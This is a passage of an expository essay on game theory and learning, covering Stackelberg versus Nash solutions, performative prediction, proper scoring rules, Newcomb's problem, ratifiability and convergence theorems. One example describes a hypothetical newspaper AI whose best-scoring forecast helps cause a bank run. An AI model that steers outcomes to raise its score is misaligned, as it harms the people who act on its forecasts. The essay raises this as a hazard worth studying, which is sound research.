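Alice's announcement comes close to a *Stackelberg solution*, the best strategy for a player who commits first, knowing that the other side will respond. Announcing exactly 50 per cent would earn her a full penny, provided Bob breaks his tie by showing heads. If $b(s)$ is Bob's best response to her strategy $s$, she maximises $u_A(s, b(s))$, where $s$ also determines Bob's response. In a Nash equilibrium, she maximises $u_A(s, s_B)$ with Bob's strategy $s_B$ fixed.

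The power to commit can't hurt Alice if Bob breaks ties in her favour, because she can always announce her equilibrium strategy, and Bob's equilibrium strategy is a best response to it. In a zero-sum game it doesn't help her either, since by the minimax theorem the order of moves makes no difference.

### Models that change the data they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies the same distinction in machine learning. If a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default, it may charge them a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions *performative* because they influence what they predict.

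Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss, or error, on a case $z$. A model is *performatively stable* if it is best for the data that its own use brings about:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss after the data had responded to that other model:

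$$\theta_O = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

Anyone who retrains a stable model on its own data gets the same model back. An optimal model may not survive retraining.

Performative optimality is a Stackelberg solution. Perdomo and colleagues consider a bank that commits to a classifier by deploying it. Loan applicants learn how the classifier works and change their features, such as the number of credit lines they hold, to get a better result, weighing the benefit against the cost of the change. The bank's Stackelberg solution is the classifier with the lowest loss after the applicants respond, which is the definition of performative optimality.

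### A coin that follows its forecast

Their simplest example is a coin whose bias depends on a feature $x$, equal to 1 or −1, and on the forecast. The outcome $y$ is 1 with probability $\frac12 + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)x$. The model's forecast is $\frac12 + \theta x$, and its loss is the squared error. The parameter $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the coin's bias responds to the forecast, and is unrelated to the epsilon of an epsilon-Nash equilibrium.

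Suppose someone deploys $\theta'$ and then uses the resulting data to evaluate a model $\theta$. The expected loss is

$$\tfrac14 - (\mu + \varepsilon\theta')^2 + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta' - \theta)^2.$$

The first two terms come from the coin's randomness, which shrinks as the coin becomes more biased. The last term is the model's inaccuracy.

A stable model must have zero inaccuracy when $\theta' = \theta$, so $\theta = \mu + \varepsilon\theta$ and $\theta_S = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. To find an optimal model, we set $\theta' = \theta$ before minimising the loss. The loss is then $\frac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta_O = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

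With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the stable $\theta$ is 0.133, with a loss of 0.2322, and the optimal $\theta$ is 0.2, with a loss of 0.2300. When $x = 1$, the stable model predicts a 63.3 per cent chance, which matches the true chance. The optimal model predicts 70 per cent when the true chance is 65 per cent. The optimal model still has the lower loss because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the loss by more than the error adds.

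Suppose a team deploys the optimal model and then retrains on each new batch of data:

| Deployed $\theta$ | Its loss | Retrained $\theta$ | Loss of retrained model on the current data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2000 | 0.2300 | 0.1500 | 0.2275 |
| 0.1500 | 0.2313 | 0.1375 | 0.2311 |
| 0.1375 | 0.2320 | 0.1344 | 0.2319 |
| 0.1333 | 0.2322 | 0.1333 | 0.2322 |

The team makes the same mistake as Alice's adviser. Each retrained model does better on the data at hand, but once the team deploys it, the coin responds and the loss rises.

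*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), splits the effect of changing a model into two parts. *Learning* is the change in loss on the current data, and *steering* is the further change in loss as the data respond to the new model. Changing the model from 0.133 to 0.2 raises the loss by 0.0044 through learning and lowers it by 0.0067 through steering. When a model is stable, learning cannot lower the loss, but steering may still do so.

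### Stable predictions as Nash equilibria

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) describes a game whose Nash equilibria are exactly the stable predictions. A forecaster reports a probability distribution $p$ over outcomes, and the true distribution is then $f(p)$. A scoring rule $S(p,q)$ gives the expected score of report $p$ when the true distribution is $q$. It is *strictly proper* if, for any fixed $q$, only the report $q$ maximizes the expected score.

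The first player picks $p$ and receives $S(p,q)$. The second player picks $q$ and receives $S(q, f(p))$. Because the scoring rule $S$ is strictly proper, the first player's best response is $p = q$ and the second player's is $q = f(p)$. In a Nash equilibrium both hold, so $p = f(p)$, and the forecast is accurate after people have reacted to it. Conversely, any $p$ that satisfies $p = f(p)$ gives an equilibrium with $q = p$.

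If the second player sees $p$ before choosing, it still picks $f(p)$. The first player now maximises $S(p, f(p))$, and the solution is a performatively optimal forecast.

The Stackelberg solution need not be a Nash equilibrium of the game in which both players choose at once. In the coin example, the second player responds to the optimal model, $\theta = 0.2$, with 0.15, and the first player would then gain by switching to 0.15. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), conflates the two in an appendix, where it calls the Stackelberg solution the Nash equilibrium and says that it corresponds to performative optimality.

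The appendix would be right about a different game, in which the second player's strategy is a rule for replying to every possible model. In that game, changing $\theta$ also changes the reply, so 0.2 is the first player's best choice against that rule. An analyst who uses the word "equilibrium" should therefore say whether the other side's strategy is a single move or a rule for replying.

The optimal forecast can be an alarming one. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability $p$ of a run on a bank. Readers act on the forecast, so the true probability is

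$$f(p) = p - \tfrac32 (p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all stable. But under the quadratic scoring rule, a common proper rule, the forecast with the highest expected score is 100 per cent, which makes the true probability of a run 94.6 per cent. That forecast has an expected score of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for an accurate forecast of 10 per cent, and the score does not take into account whether the bank survives.

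This inaccuracy is not specific to one scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for smooth reactions drawn at random under mild conditions, an optimal forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is almost never accurate. In their simulations of 948 random linear reactions with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the optimal forecast and the true distribution averaged 0.10.

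For yes-or-no questions, a designer can construct scoring rules that bring the optimal forecast as close to the truth as desired, if there is a limit on how sharply people react to the forecast. These rules would be hard to use because they penalize errors near some probabilities exponentially more than errors near others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the optimal forecast arbitrarily close to the truth.

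### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model. It uses three quantities:

- the sensitivity $\varepsilon$, which is the furthest the data distribution can move per unit of change in $\theta$. They measure movement by the earth mover's distance, the amount of probability that shifts multiplied by how far it travels;
- the smoothness $L$, which limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change;
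- the curvature $\gamma$, which is the least that the loss bends upward in any direction.

If $\rho = \varepsilon L/\gamma$ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most $\rho$, and by exactly 0.25 in the coin example.

The proof compares two effects. Curvature limits how far the best model moves when the data shift, and sensitivity limits how far the data shift when the model changes. If the product of the two effects is below one, any two starting models are closer together after retraining, and repeated retraining makes them converge to the same model.

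Without the condition, retraining can go on forever. Suppose $\theta$ is a forecast between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0. No stable forecast exists, for the same reason that matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, but there is an optimal forecast, which is exactly one half.

Such sudden jumps occur in practice. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can change a student's prospects.

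The choice between a stable model and an optimal one matters less when the data respond only weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If $\varepsilon$ in the coin example were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the stable and optimal values of $\theta$ would be 0.105 and 0.111.

### Randomising over models

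Randomising restores an equilibrium in matching pennies, and it also helps when the data depend on the deployed model. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) have a no-regret learner deploy $T$ models in turn, then draw one of them at random for each later use. They prove that this mixture is stable to within the learner's regret per round, whatever form that dependence takes.

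The proof is short. Regret compares the learner's loss with that of the best single model on the data that actually appeared. Stability makes the same comparison, because it evaluates every alternative on the data that the deployed models brought about. The two differ only by sampling noise, which averages to zero.

In the example with no stable forecast, the learner can retrain on all the data so far instead of only the latest batch. Its forecasts then approach one half, and the mixture becomes both stable and optimal in the limit.

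A stable mixture is a weaker kind of equilibrium than the mixed-strategy equilibrium in matching pennies. The data depend on the model in use, not on the mixture as a whole, so model and data are correlated. The learner can't gain by switching to one fixed model if the data stay as they were, which is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete when $\rho$ is clearly above 1, even if the loss is smooth and strongly curved. The method avoids this obstacle because it only has to find the weaker equilibrium.

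The drawback is that the number of deployments grows as a power of the precision required. A social media company may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but replace its model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026) later reduced the number of deployments to roughly $d\log(1/\delta)$ for a model with $d$ parameters and a precision of $\delta$, in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*. They also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better once $\delta$ is below about $1/d$.

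The starting point is a minimax argument with two players. One picks a mixture of models, and the other picks a single alternative. The second player earns the amount by which the alternative beats the mixture on the mixture's own data. If the second player had to announce the alternative first, the first player could copy it, and the margin would be zero. For convex losses, the order of play doesn't matter, so some mixture must limit every alternative to a margin as close to zero as desired.

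The algorithm finds such a mixture by elimination. It deploys a model and estimates the slope of the loss on the resulting data. The slope divides the possible alternatives in two, and those on one side can't beat the deployed model on that data. The algorithm eliminates them and deploys a model from the region that remains. It repeats this until very little is left, then uses a linear program to choose weights for the deployed models so that the mixture does about as well as any alternative.

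If $\rho$ is at most 1 and the loss is convex, averaging the parameters of this mixture gives a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo show that for one non-convex loss, every possible mixture has an alternative that beats it by at least a quarter.

These methods all find stable models. Farina and Perdomo point out that every known algorithm for finding optimal models relies on much stronger assumptions about how the data change in response to the model.

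### Newcomb's problem

An environment can also respond to a strategy before the agent acts. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box that contains \$1,000. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to two-box.

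Let $p$ be the probability that the agent one-boxes, and $m$ the probability that the million is there. The agent's expected winnings are

$$1{,}000{,}000\,m + 1{,}000\,(1-p).$$

If $m$ is fixed, the agent should two-box, because that adds \$1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. A predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets \$1,000. But if the predictor reads the agent's strategy, so that $m = p$, the agent's expected payoff is $1{,}000 + 999{,}000\,p$. The agent then does best by always one-boxing, which yields \$1,000,000.

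The two answers correspond to the two solutions in the coin example. If the predictor is a player who wants to predict correctly, the only Nash equilibrium is for the agent to two-box and the predictor to leave the box empty. One-boxing is the agent's Stackelberg solution. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about whether someone already standing in front of the boxes should one-box. Both agree that a designer who chooses the agent's program before the predictor reads it should make it one-box.

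### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study what *value-based* learners do in Newcomb's problem and other environments that respond to their policy. Such a learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate.

The answer depends on ratifiability, an idea from philosophy. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it might take has the highest expected reward available, given that the environment responds to that policy. It is *weakly ratifiable* if the actions it might take all have the same expected reward, even if some action it never takes would be better.

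Two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem. An agent that one-boxes with probability $p = 1/2$ averages \$500,000 when it one-boxes and \$501,000 when it two-boxes. Two-boxing yields \$1,000 more at every value of $p$.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be strongly ratifiable. They assume that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it ends up choosing the actions it estimates to be best. If some other action were better under the final policy, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would abandon that policy. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner can therefore settle only on two-boxing. Each step towards two-boxing looks like an improvement, as each round of retraining did for the coin, but the average reward falls.

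If the learner stops trying some actions, the theorem guarantees only weak ratifiability. Every policy that always takes the same action, including one-boxing, is weakly ratifiable, so a learner that stopped exploring early enough could still get the million.

The result depends on what the predictor responds to. Bell and colleagues' predictor knows the agent's probabilities. If it instead predicted each choice with fixed high accuracy, even when the agent randomised, one-boxing would usually earn \$1,000,000 and two-boxing \$1,000. That environment would be an ordinary Markov decision process, and a standard learner would learn to one-box in it.

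In other problems, a ratifiable policy is also optimal. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he expects the agent to choose. Choosing each city half the time is the only strongly ratifiable policy and the only optimal one. More generally, in a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the policy and plays a best response, only a policy with the best guaranteed payoff can be ratifiable.

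If an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy, the policy is strongly ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. Suppose both players earn 2 if they both choose $a$, 1 if they both choose $b$, and nothing if they choose differently. Three policies are strongly ratifiable: always choosing $a$, always choosing $b$, and choosing $a$ with probability 1/3 and $b$ otherwise. They earn 2, 1 and 2/3 on average, so a policy can be strongly ratifiable and still be a poor choice.

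A strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the policy. Bell and colleagues prove this with Kakutani's theorem, which Nash also used. They also construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but common learning algorithms move away from this policy and almost surely never converge.

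### The infra-Bayesian experiments

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that evaluates whole policies. Their approach, *infra-Bayesianism*, separates two kinds of uncertainty. When the agent has good reason to assign probabilities, it averages over the possibilities as a Bayesian would. Otherwise, it keeps a set of possible models and scores each policy by its expected reward under the model that is worst for that policy. It then chooses the policy with the highest score.

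In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds \$1 and the opaque box holds \$10 or nothing. A predictor of accuracy $c$ reads the agent's probability $p$ of one-boxing and predicts one-boxing with probability $p(2c-1) + (1-c)$. At $c = 1$ this equals $p$, and at $c = 0.5$ it is one half whatever the agent does. The expected reward is

$$10\,[\,p(2c-1) + 1 - c\,] + (1-p),$$

which rises with $p$ if $c$ is above 0.55 and falls if $c$ is below it. At 0.55, every policy earns \$5.50.

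The agent compared a range of values of $p$ and consistently chose the best one, two-boxing below the threshold and one-boxing above it. However, it was given all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. With only one possible model, the worst-case expected payoff is the same as the ordinary expected payoff. The agent succeeded because it evaluated each policy together with the prediction that policy would cause, and any agent that did this with the same information would have made the same choice.

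Two other experiments tested the worst-case rule in environments that don't read the agent's policy. In the first, arm 1 of a slot machine pays between 30 and 70 per cent of the time and arm 2 between 40 and 80 per cent. The odds can change in any way within these ranges from round to round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees at least a 40 per cent chance of a payout. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, and with a uniform prior it would also choose arm 2.

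In the second, one arm gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, but in "risky" worlds the agent occasionally loses 1,000 on the better arm. The Bayesian agents began with a definite probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated that probability as unknown. The table gives the results for agents that always chose the arm that looked best.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
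|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a badly wrong prior caused, but did no better than a Bayesian with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution made its median regret about a hundred times as high. The implementation handles only single-step problems with few outcomes and few hypotheses, so it is still unclear whether such an agent could learn, in a more realistic setting, that its environment responds to its policy.

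### Which solution fits

The Stackelberg solution gives the committing player the best result after the other side responds. Stability is easier to check, because a team only has to retrain the model on current data and see whether it changes. To check that a model is optimal, the team must know how every other model would perform on the data each would bring about. Stable forecasts are also accurate in the forecasting game, so people can rely on them. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they bring about give no reason to change them, even when a better model exists.

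Whether to change strategy depends mainly on whether the other side will change its behaviour in response. Suppose a team using the stable model for the coin considers switching to 0.2. The loss falls by 0.0022 if the coin responds and rises by 0.0044 if it keeps its present odds, so the switch is worthwhile only if the team thinks the chance of a response is above two thirds. In Newcomb's problem with the original payoffs, by contrast, one-boxing is the better strategy as long as a predictor that reads the strategy is accurate more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

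The player must also be able to keep the commitment. Once Bob has settled on heads, Alice is tempted to show heads more often, so he has reason to believe her announcement only if he can check it or if she can't change her strategy in secret. Otherwise, her announcement gives him no reason to change his play, and the Nash equilibrium is the better prediction. A carmaker that installs the same driving software in every car can commit more credibly, because other drivers can see for years how the cars behave.

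Even a player who can commit should consider what the objective leaves out. The newspaper's AI, for example, gets its best score by helping to cause a bank run. Kehrenberg and colleagues likewise advise election forecasters not to model how voters react to the forecast, even if this would make it more accurate, because a forecast should be simple enough to audit and should not be used to manipulate voters.

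## Checking whether the two sides could learn their way to equilibrium

If neither side can commit, the Nash equilibrium is the usual prediction, but its definition doesn't cover how Alice and Bob would come to play it. They might reason their way to it before the first round or learn it by playing many rounds.

### What the players would have to know

Suppose Alice and Bob are both rational, meaning that each plays a best response to some belief about the other. Suppose also that this is *common knowledge*, which means that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In 1984 the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out that such players will use *rationalizable* strategies, which are the ones that remain after repeatedly deleting every strategy that isn't a best response to any belief about the strategies still left.

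Sometimes this is enough. If a bystander paid Alice three pennies whenever she showed heads, heads would be her best action whatever Bob did. Knowing that she is rational, Bob would show tails. Heads for Alice and tails for Bob would be the game's only Nash equilibrium.

In ordinary matching pennies, the procedure deletes nothing, because heads and tails are each a best response to some belief about the other player. Alice can show heads because she expects heads from Bob, even if he is about to show tails. In the stag hunt, if Alice expects Bob to hunt stag and Bob expects Alice to hunt hare, it is rational for her to hunt stag and for him to hunt hare, and she catches nothing.

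In each case, at least one side has a wrong belief about the other. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives conditions on the players' knowledge that would rule this out. In the simplest case, which follows directly from the definition, if each player is rational and knows their own payoffs and the strategies the others have chosen, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

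Their result for mixed strategies is about beliefs. A player's *conjecture* is the set of probabilities that the player gives to the other's actions. If Alice and Bob each know both sets of payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Bob thinks Alice might show heads. He knows her payoffs and her conjecture, and he knows she is rational, so heads must be a best response to her conjecture. This holds for every action he thinks she might take, so his conjecture, read as a strategy for Alice, is a best response to hers, read as a strategy for Bob. The same argument works with the players swapped.

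In matching pennies, each player must therefore think that the other is equally likely to show heads or tails. Neither has to toss a coin. Alice may have a private reason for showing heads, as long as Bob doesn't know it.

This result doesn't require common knowledge when there are two players. With three or more, Aumann and Brandenburger also require a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures, because otherwise Alice and Bob could disagree about what a third player will do.

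The hardest condition to meet is knowing the other side's conjecture. Alice could look up Bob's payoffs, but she can rarely see what he expects of her. Playing many rounds might give them both the information they lack.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave conditions under which repeated play is enough. Alice and Bob play the same game for ever, and payoffs count for less the later they arrive. The theorem needs three things:

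- Each player knows their own payoffs and sees every action. They needn't know each other's payoffs, or even that the other is rational.
- Each starts with a prior over the other's strategies for the whole repeated game, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to it.
- Each prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy that the other really uses. This is the *grain of truth*.

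For any positive epsilon, play then eventually gets arbitrarily close to the play of an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The first step in the argument is that the players learn to predict each other. Suppose Alice's prior gives probability $w$ to Bob's true strategy, and that this strategy is deterministic. The product of the probabilities she gives to his successive moves can never fall below $w$. If $w$ is one in a million, she can give his actual move a probability of one half or less in at most 19 rounds, because twenty halvings would take the product below one in a million. Those rounds may be spread out, but after the last of them she always considers his actual move more likely than not.

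If Bob randomises, Alice learns the probabilities he uses but not the result of each draw. Her forecasts also become accurate for the whole future, not just the next round. This matters because a patient player's best response depends on what happens much later.

Second, each player is now best-responding to a nearly correct forecast, which is nearly what a Nash equilibrium requires. But the forecasts are accurate only about what the players will see. A third step closes this gap, and it depends on the players knowing their payoffs.

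### A class with a grain of truth

The grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy because it is circular. Alice's prior has to cover Bob's strategy, which is a best response to his prior. His prior, in turn, has to cover her strategy, which is a best response to hers. One small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma satisfies the condition. In each round, both players earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns nothing.

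A *grim-trigger* strategy cooperates until a given round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The class includes one strategy that never defects first.

Suppose Alice is certain that Bob's strategy is in this class. Once either player has defected, she expects him to defect for ever, so she should do the same. Until then, she only has to decide when to defect. Suppose also that payoffs lose a tenth of their value with each round of delay, and that she is sure he will cooperate this round. Defecting now is worth $4 + 9 = 13$. Waiting one round and then defecting is worth 12 if he defects next round and 14.7 if he doesn't. She should wait if she thinks the chance that he will defect next round is below 63 per cent.

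Whatever her prior over the class, her best response is to cooperate up to some round and defect afterwards, which is a grim-trigger strategy. The same is true of Bob. If both priors give every strategy in the class positive probability, both contain a grain of truth, and the players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

Leike and colleagues point out that this property is lost if the class also includes *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. Suppose Alice assigns probability 7/8 to Bob defecting from round 10 onward and 1/8 to him playing tit-for-tat. With the payoffs above, her best plan is to defect in round 10 herself. If Bob cooperates in that round, she learns that he is playing tit-for-tat and should go back to cooperating. But a grim-trigger strategy never goes back to cooperating, and tit-for-tat never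 defects first, so her best response is outside the enlarged class. A Bayesian player usually has to be more sophisticated than the opponents it considers possible. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

Even if the condition holds, the theorem doesn't predict a particular outcome, because the repeated game typically has a huge number of equilibria when the players are patient. *Belief Learning*, a survey by the economist John Nachbar, stresses that play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game, which may not be an equilibrium of a single round. For example, the players might cooperate for ever. The infinite horizon also matters. *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, by Sandroni and Werlang, shows that the condition doesn't guarantee approximate equilibrium play in games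 that are long but finite.

### False beliefs about untried actions

Alice may never find out how Bob would have responded to something she didn't do. For example, she may defect forever because she believes that he would never forgive her, even though he would have forgiven her at once. Kalai and Lehrer call a profile a *subjective equilibrium* if each strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything the player will observe. The beliefs may be wrong about everything else.

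Such mistakes don't undermine the theorem. We can rewrite Bob's strategy so that he plays as before until Alice departs from her strategy, and then does whatever she believed he would do. We can rewrite Alice's strategy in the same way to fit Bob's beliefs. Neither player ever departs from their strategy, so play doesn't change. But the beliefs are now true, so the rewritten strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

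This step needs both parts of the first condition. Bob has to see that Alice has departed from her strategy to respond to it. Alice has to know her payoff from each pair of actions, so that she can be wrong only about Bob's response, which is the part that can be rewritten. Even when the theorem holds, a false belief may leave her stuck in a worse equilibrium than she could have had.

When the players don't know the rewards, a false belief can keep them from ever reaching equilibrium. Suppose Alice has a safe door that gives a reward of 0.40 every round. She thinks a second door has a 90 per cent chance of giving 0.44 every round and a 10 per cent chance of being a trap that ends all her rewards forever. Her expected reward from the second door is $0.9 \times 0.44 = 0.396$ per round, which is less than 0.40, so she never tries it. If the second door is safe, she loses 0.04 per round forever,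 even though she gave the truth a 90 per cent probability.

Alice's beliefs are right about everything she sees, so she is in a subjective equilibrium. But she isn't playing a best response to her real environment, and changing a strategy can't fix this, because the game determines what is behind the door. Leike and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian agent in an unknown environment may never learn to act optimally, even with a grain of truth. If one wrong action can cause permanent damage, the agent will sensibly avoid the experiments that would correct its prior.

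### Believing that the other player is simpler

A natural way to model learning in matching pennies is to suppose that each player thinks the other is tossing a biased coin. Alice starts with a prior over all possible biases of Bob's coin and updates it after each round. If Bob really were tossing such a coin, she would learn its bias.

But Alice's own best response is to show heads with certainty whenever she thinks Bob is more likely to show heads, and tails with certainty when she thinks he is more likely to show tails. Bob shows the opposite of whichever side he thinks Alice is more likely to show. Both players' choices therefore depend on the past, although each is sure that the other's do not.

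Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that this problem isn't specific to coin tosses. Take a set of strategies for each player, which can be thought of as the strategies that the other player considers possible. For a large class of repeated games, no beliefs allow these sets to have all three of the following properties:

- *Learnability*: if both players use strategies from the sets, each learns to predict the other.
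- *Consistency*: each player's set contains a best response to that player's beliefs, or at least something very close to one.
- *Diversity*: if a set contains a strategy, the sets also contain certain simple variations on it. One is the other player's version of the strategy, with the actions relabelled in any way. Another, for a strategy that randomises, is a deterministic strategy that only ever picks actions to which the original gives at least some fixed minimum probability.

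Diversity holds if both sets contain every strategy up to the same limit on complexity, such as all strategies that depend only on the last five rounds. Consistency then fails because the best response has to depend on more than the last five rounds.

Matching pennies shows how the proof works. For any deterministic strategy in Alice's set, diversity means that Bob's set contains what Nachbar calls its "evil twin", which always shows the opposite side. If Alice played her strategy against its evil twin, then by learnability she would come to predict Bob's moves. She would then expect to lose nearly every round, when tossing a coin would let her break even. So no deterministic strategy in her set can be a best response to her beliefs.

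It also rules out the strategies that randomise. If one of them were a best response, its deterministic variation would be too, because that variation only uses actions that the randomising strategy already uses. But no deterministic strategy in the set is a best response.

The theorem applies however patient the players are if the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a single action is lower than the payoff they get by responding optimally to the opponent's most damaging mixed strategy. In matching pennies, these payoffs are −1 and 0. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games also meet this condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, both payoffs are 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out the grim-trigger class. If the players are impatient enough, it is enough that neither has an action that is at least as good as every other whatever the opponent does.

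Nachbar's earlier version of the theorem, published in 1997, left open whether players could avoid its conclusion by both randomising and settling for a nearly best response. The later theorem shows that they can't if the response must be close enough to the best one.

The result limits what players can consistently believe, but it doesn't imply that play fails to converge. If each player in matching pennies is certain, correctly, that the other tosses a fair coin every round, their beliefs are learnable and consistent. But the beliefs lack diversity, because neither player considers that the other might always show heads. A modeller who wants beliefs to be learnable and consistent therefore has to build part of the equilibrium into them from the start. Wyeth and colleagues keep a much larger class of strategies by dropping the requirement that every randomising strategy have a deterministic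 variation.

### Pennies with slightly uncertain payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, change the game of matching pennies rather than make assumptions about how the players form their beliefs. Before the first round, they add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. Each player learns only their own payoffs, which then stay fixed.

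Suppose Bob's payoff when both show heads is −0.97 instead of −1, and his other payoffs stay the same. He is then indifferent between heads and tails only if he thinks Alice will show heads with probability exactly 200/397, or about 0.5038. If he expects any other probability, one of the two is strictly better for him, and a perfectly rational player always chooses it.

Bob's forecast depends on what he has seen. After ten rounds there are $4^{10}$ possible histories, about a million, so he can have at most that many forecasts. The forecast that would make him indifferent depends on payoffs drawn from a continuous range, so the chance that it is one of these is zero. The same is true after any number of rounds. If the players care only about the current round, with probability one neither ever randomises.

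Each round therefore has a loser. The loser chose the losing side because it looked better, so they must have given the winner's actual move a probability of at most about one half. At least one player makes a bad forecast in every round, whatever learning rule they use.

Players who care about the future are harder to deal with, because they may be willing to lose now in order to influence what happens later. Foster and Young extend the result to them in three steps:

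1. Suppose both players learn to predict. Each can expect roughly zero from tossing a fair coin for ever. As the game is nearly zero-sum and their forecasts are nearly right, neither can expect much more than that.
2. If Alice were almost certain to show a particular side, Bob would foresee it and expect to win nearly a whole penny, which contradicts the first step. Both must therefore keep randomising, for as many rounds in a row as one likes.
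3. Alice must then be indifferent between showing heads throughout such a stretch and showing tails throughout it. If the stretch is long enough, this fixes one of her payoffs exactly once the others are given, and the chance of drawing that exact payoff is zero.

The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, if the random amounts are small enough. It assumes that the players optimise exactly and learn only from observed actions. Under these conditions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium.

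This doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer. With a continuous range of payoffs, Bob could be any of infinitely many types, and Alice gives each type a probability of zero, so her prior has no grain of truth. If payoffs came only in whole hundredths of a penny, each type could have a positive probability, and the argument would no longer work.

The result is also about the players' forecasts, and how often each side comes up may still match an equilibrium. In *fictitious play*, each player predicts the other's next move from how often the other has shown each side so far, and responds to that prediction. This amounts to treating the other player as a coin with a fixed bias. Suppose Alice starts as if she had seen 1.5 heads and 2 tails from Bob, and Bob starts as if he had seen 2 heads and 1.5 tails from her. Alice then shows tails three times in a row, then heads seven times, then tails eleven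 times. In the long run, each player shows heads half the time, as in the equilibrium. But the runs keep getting longer, and a player who noticed them could win most rounds.

Exact optimisation may be the least realistic assumption. A player with a penalty for reacting, as in Ortega and Legg's model, randomises almost evenly when two actions are almost equally good, so a small change in payoffs hardly affects its behaviour. *Belief Learning* reports that a version of fictitious play with nearly optimal players converges to approximate equilibrium play in all zero-sum games. Foster and Young's theorem is therefore not a strong reason to distrust the equilibrium for the hostile slot machines.

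### Learning rules that ignore the other side's payoffs

Players may adjust their strategies by some rule, such as moving towards whatever has given high payoffs, without forming beliefs at all. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such a rule *uncoupled* if it doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs, though it may depend on the player's own payoffs and on everyone's current strategy. Gradient steps and fictitious play are both uncoupled.

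"Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" proves that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The proof doesn't assume that the players are rational or that their adjustments improve their payoffs.

One of their examples has three players, who each show one side of a coin. Alice wants to show a different side from Bob, Bob from Carol, and Carol from Alice. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

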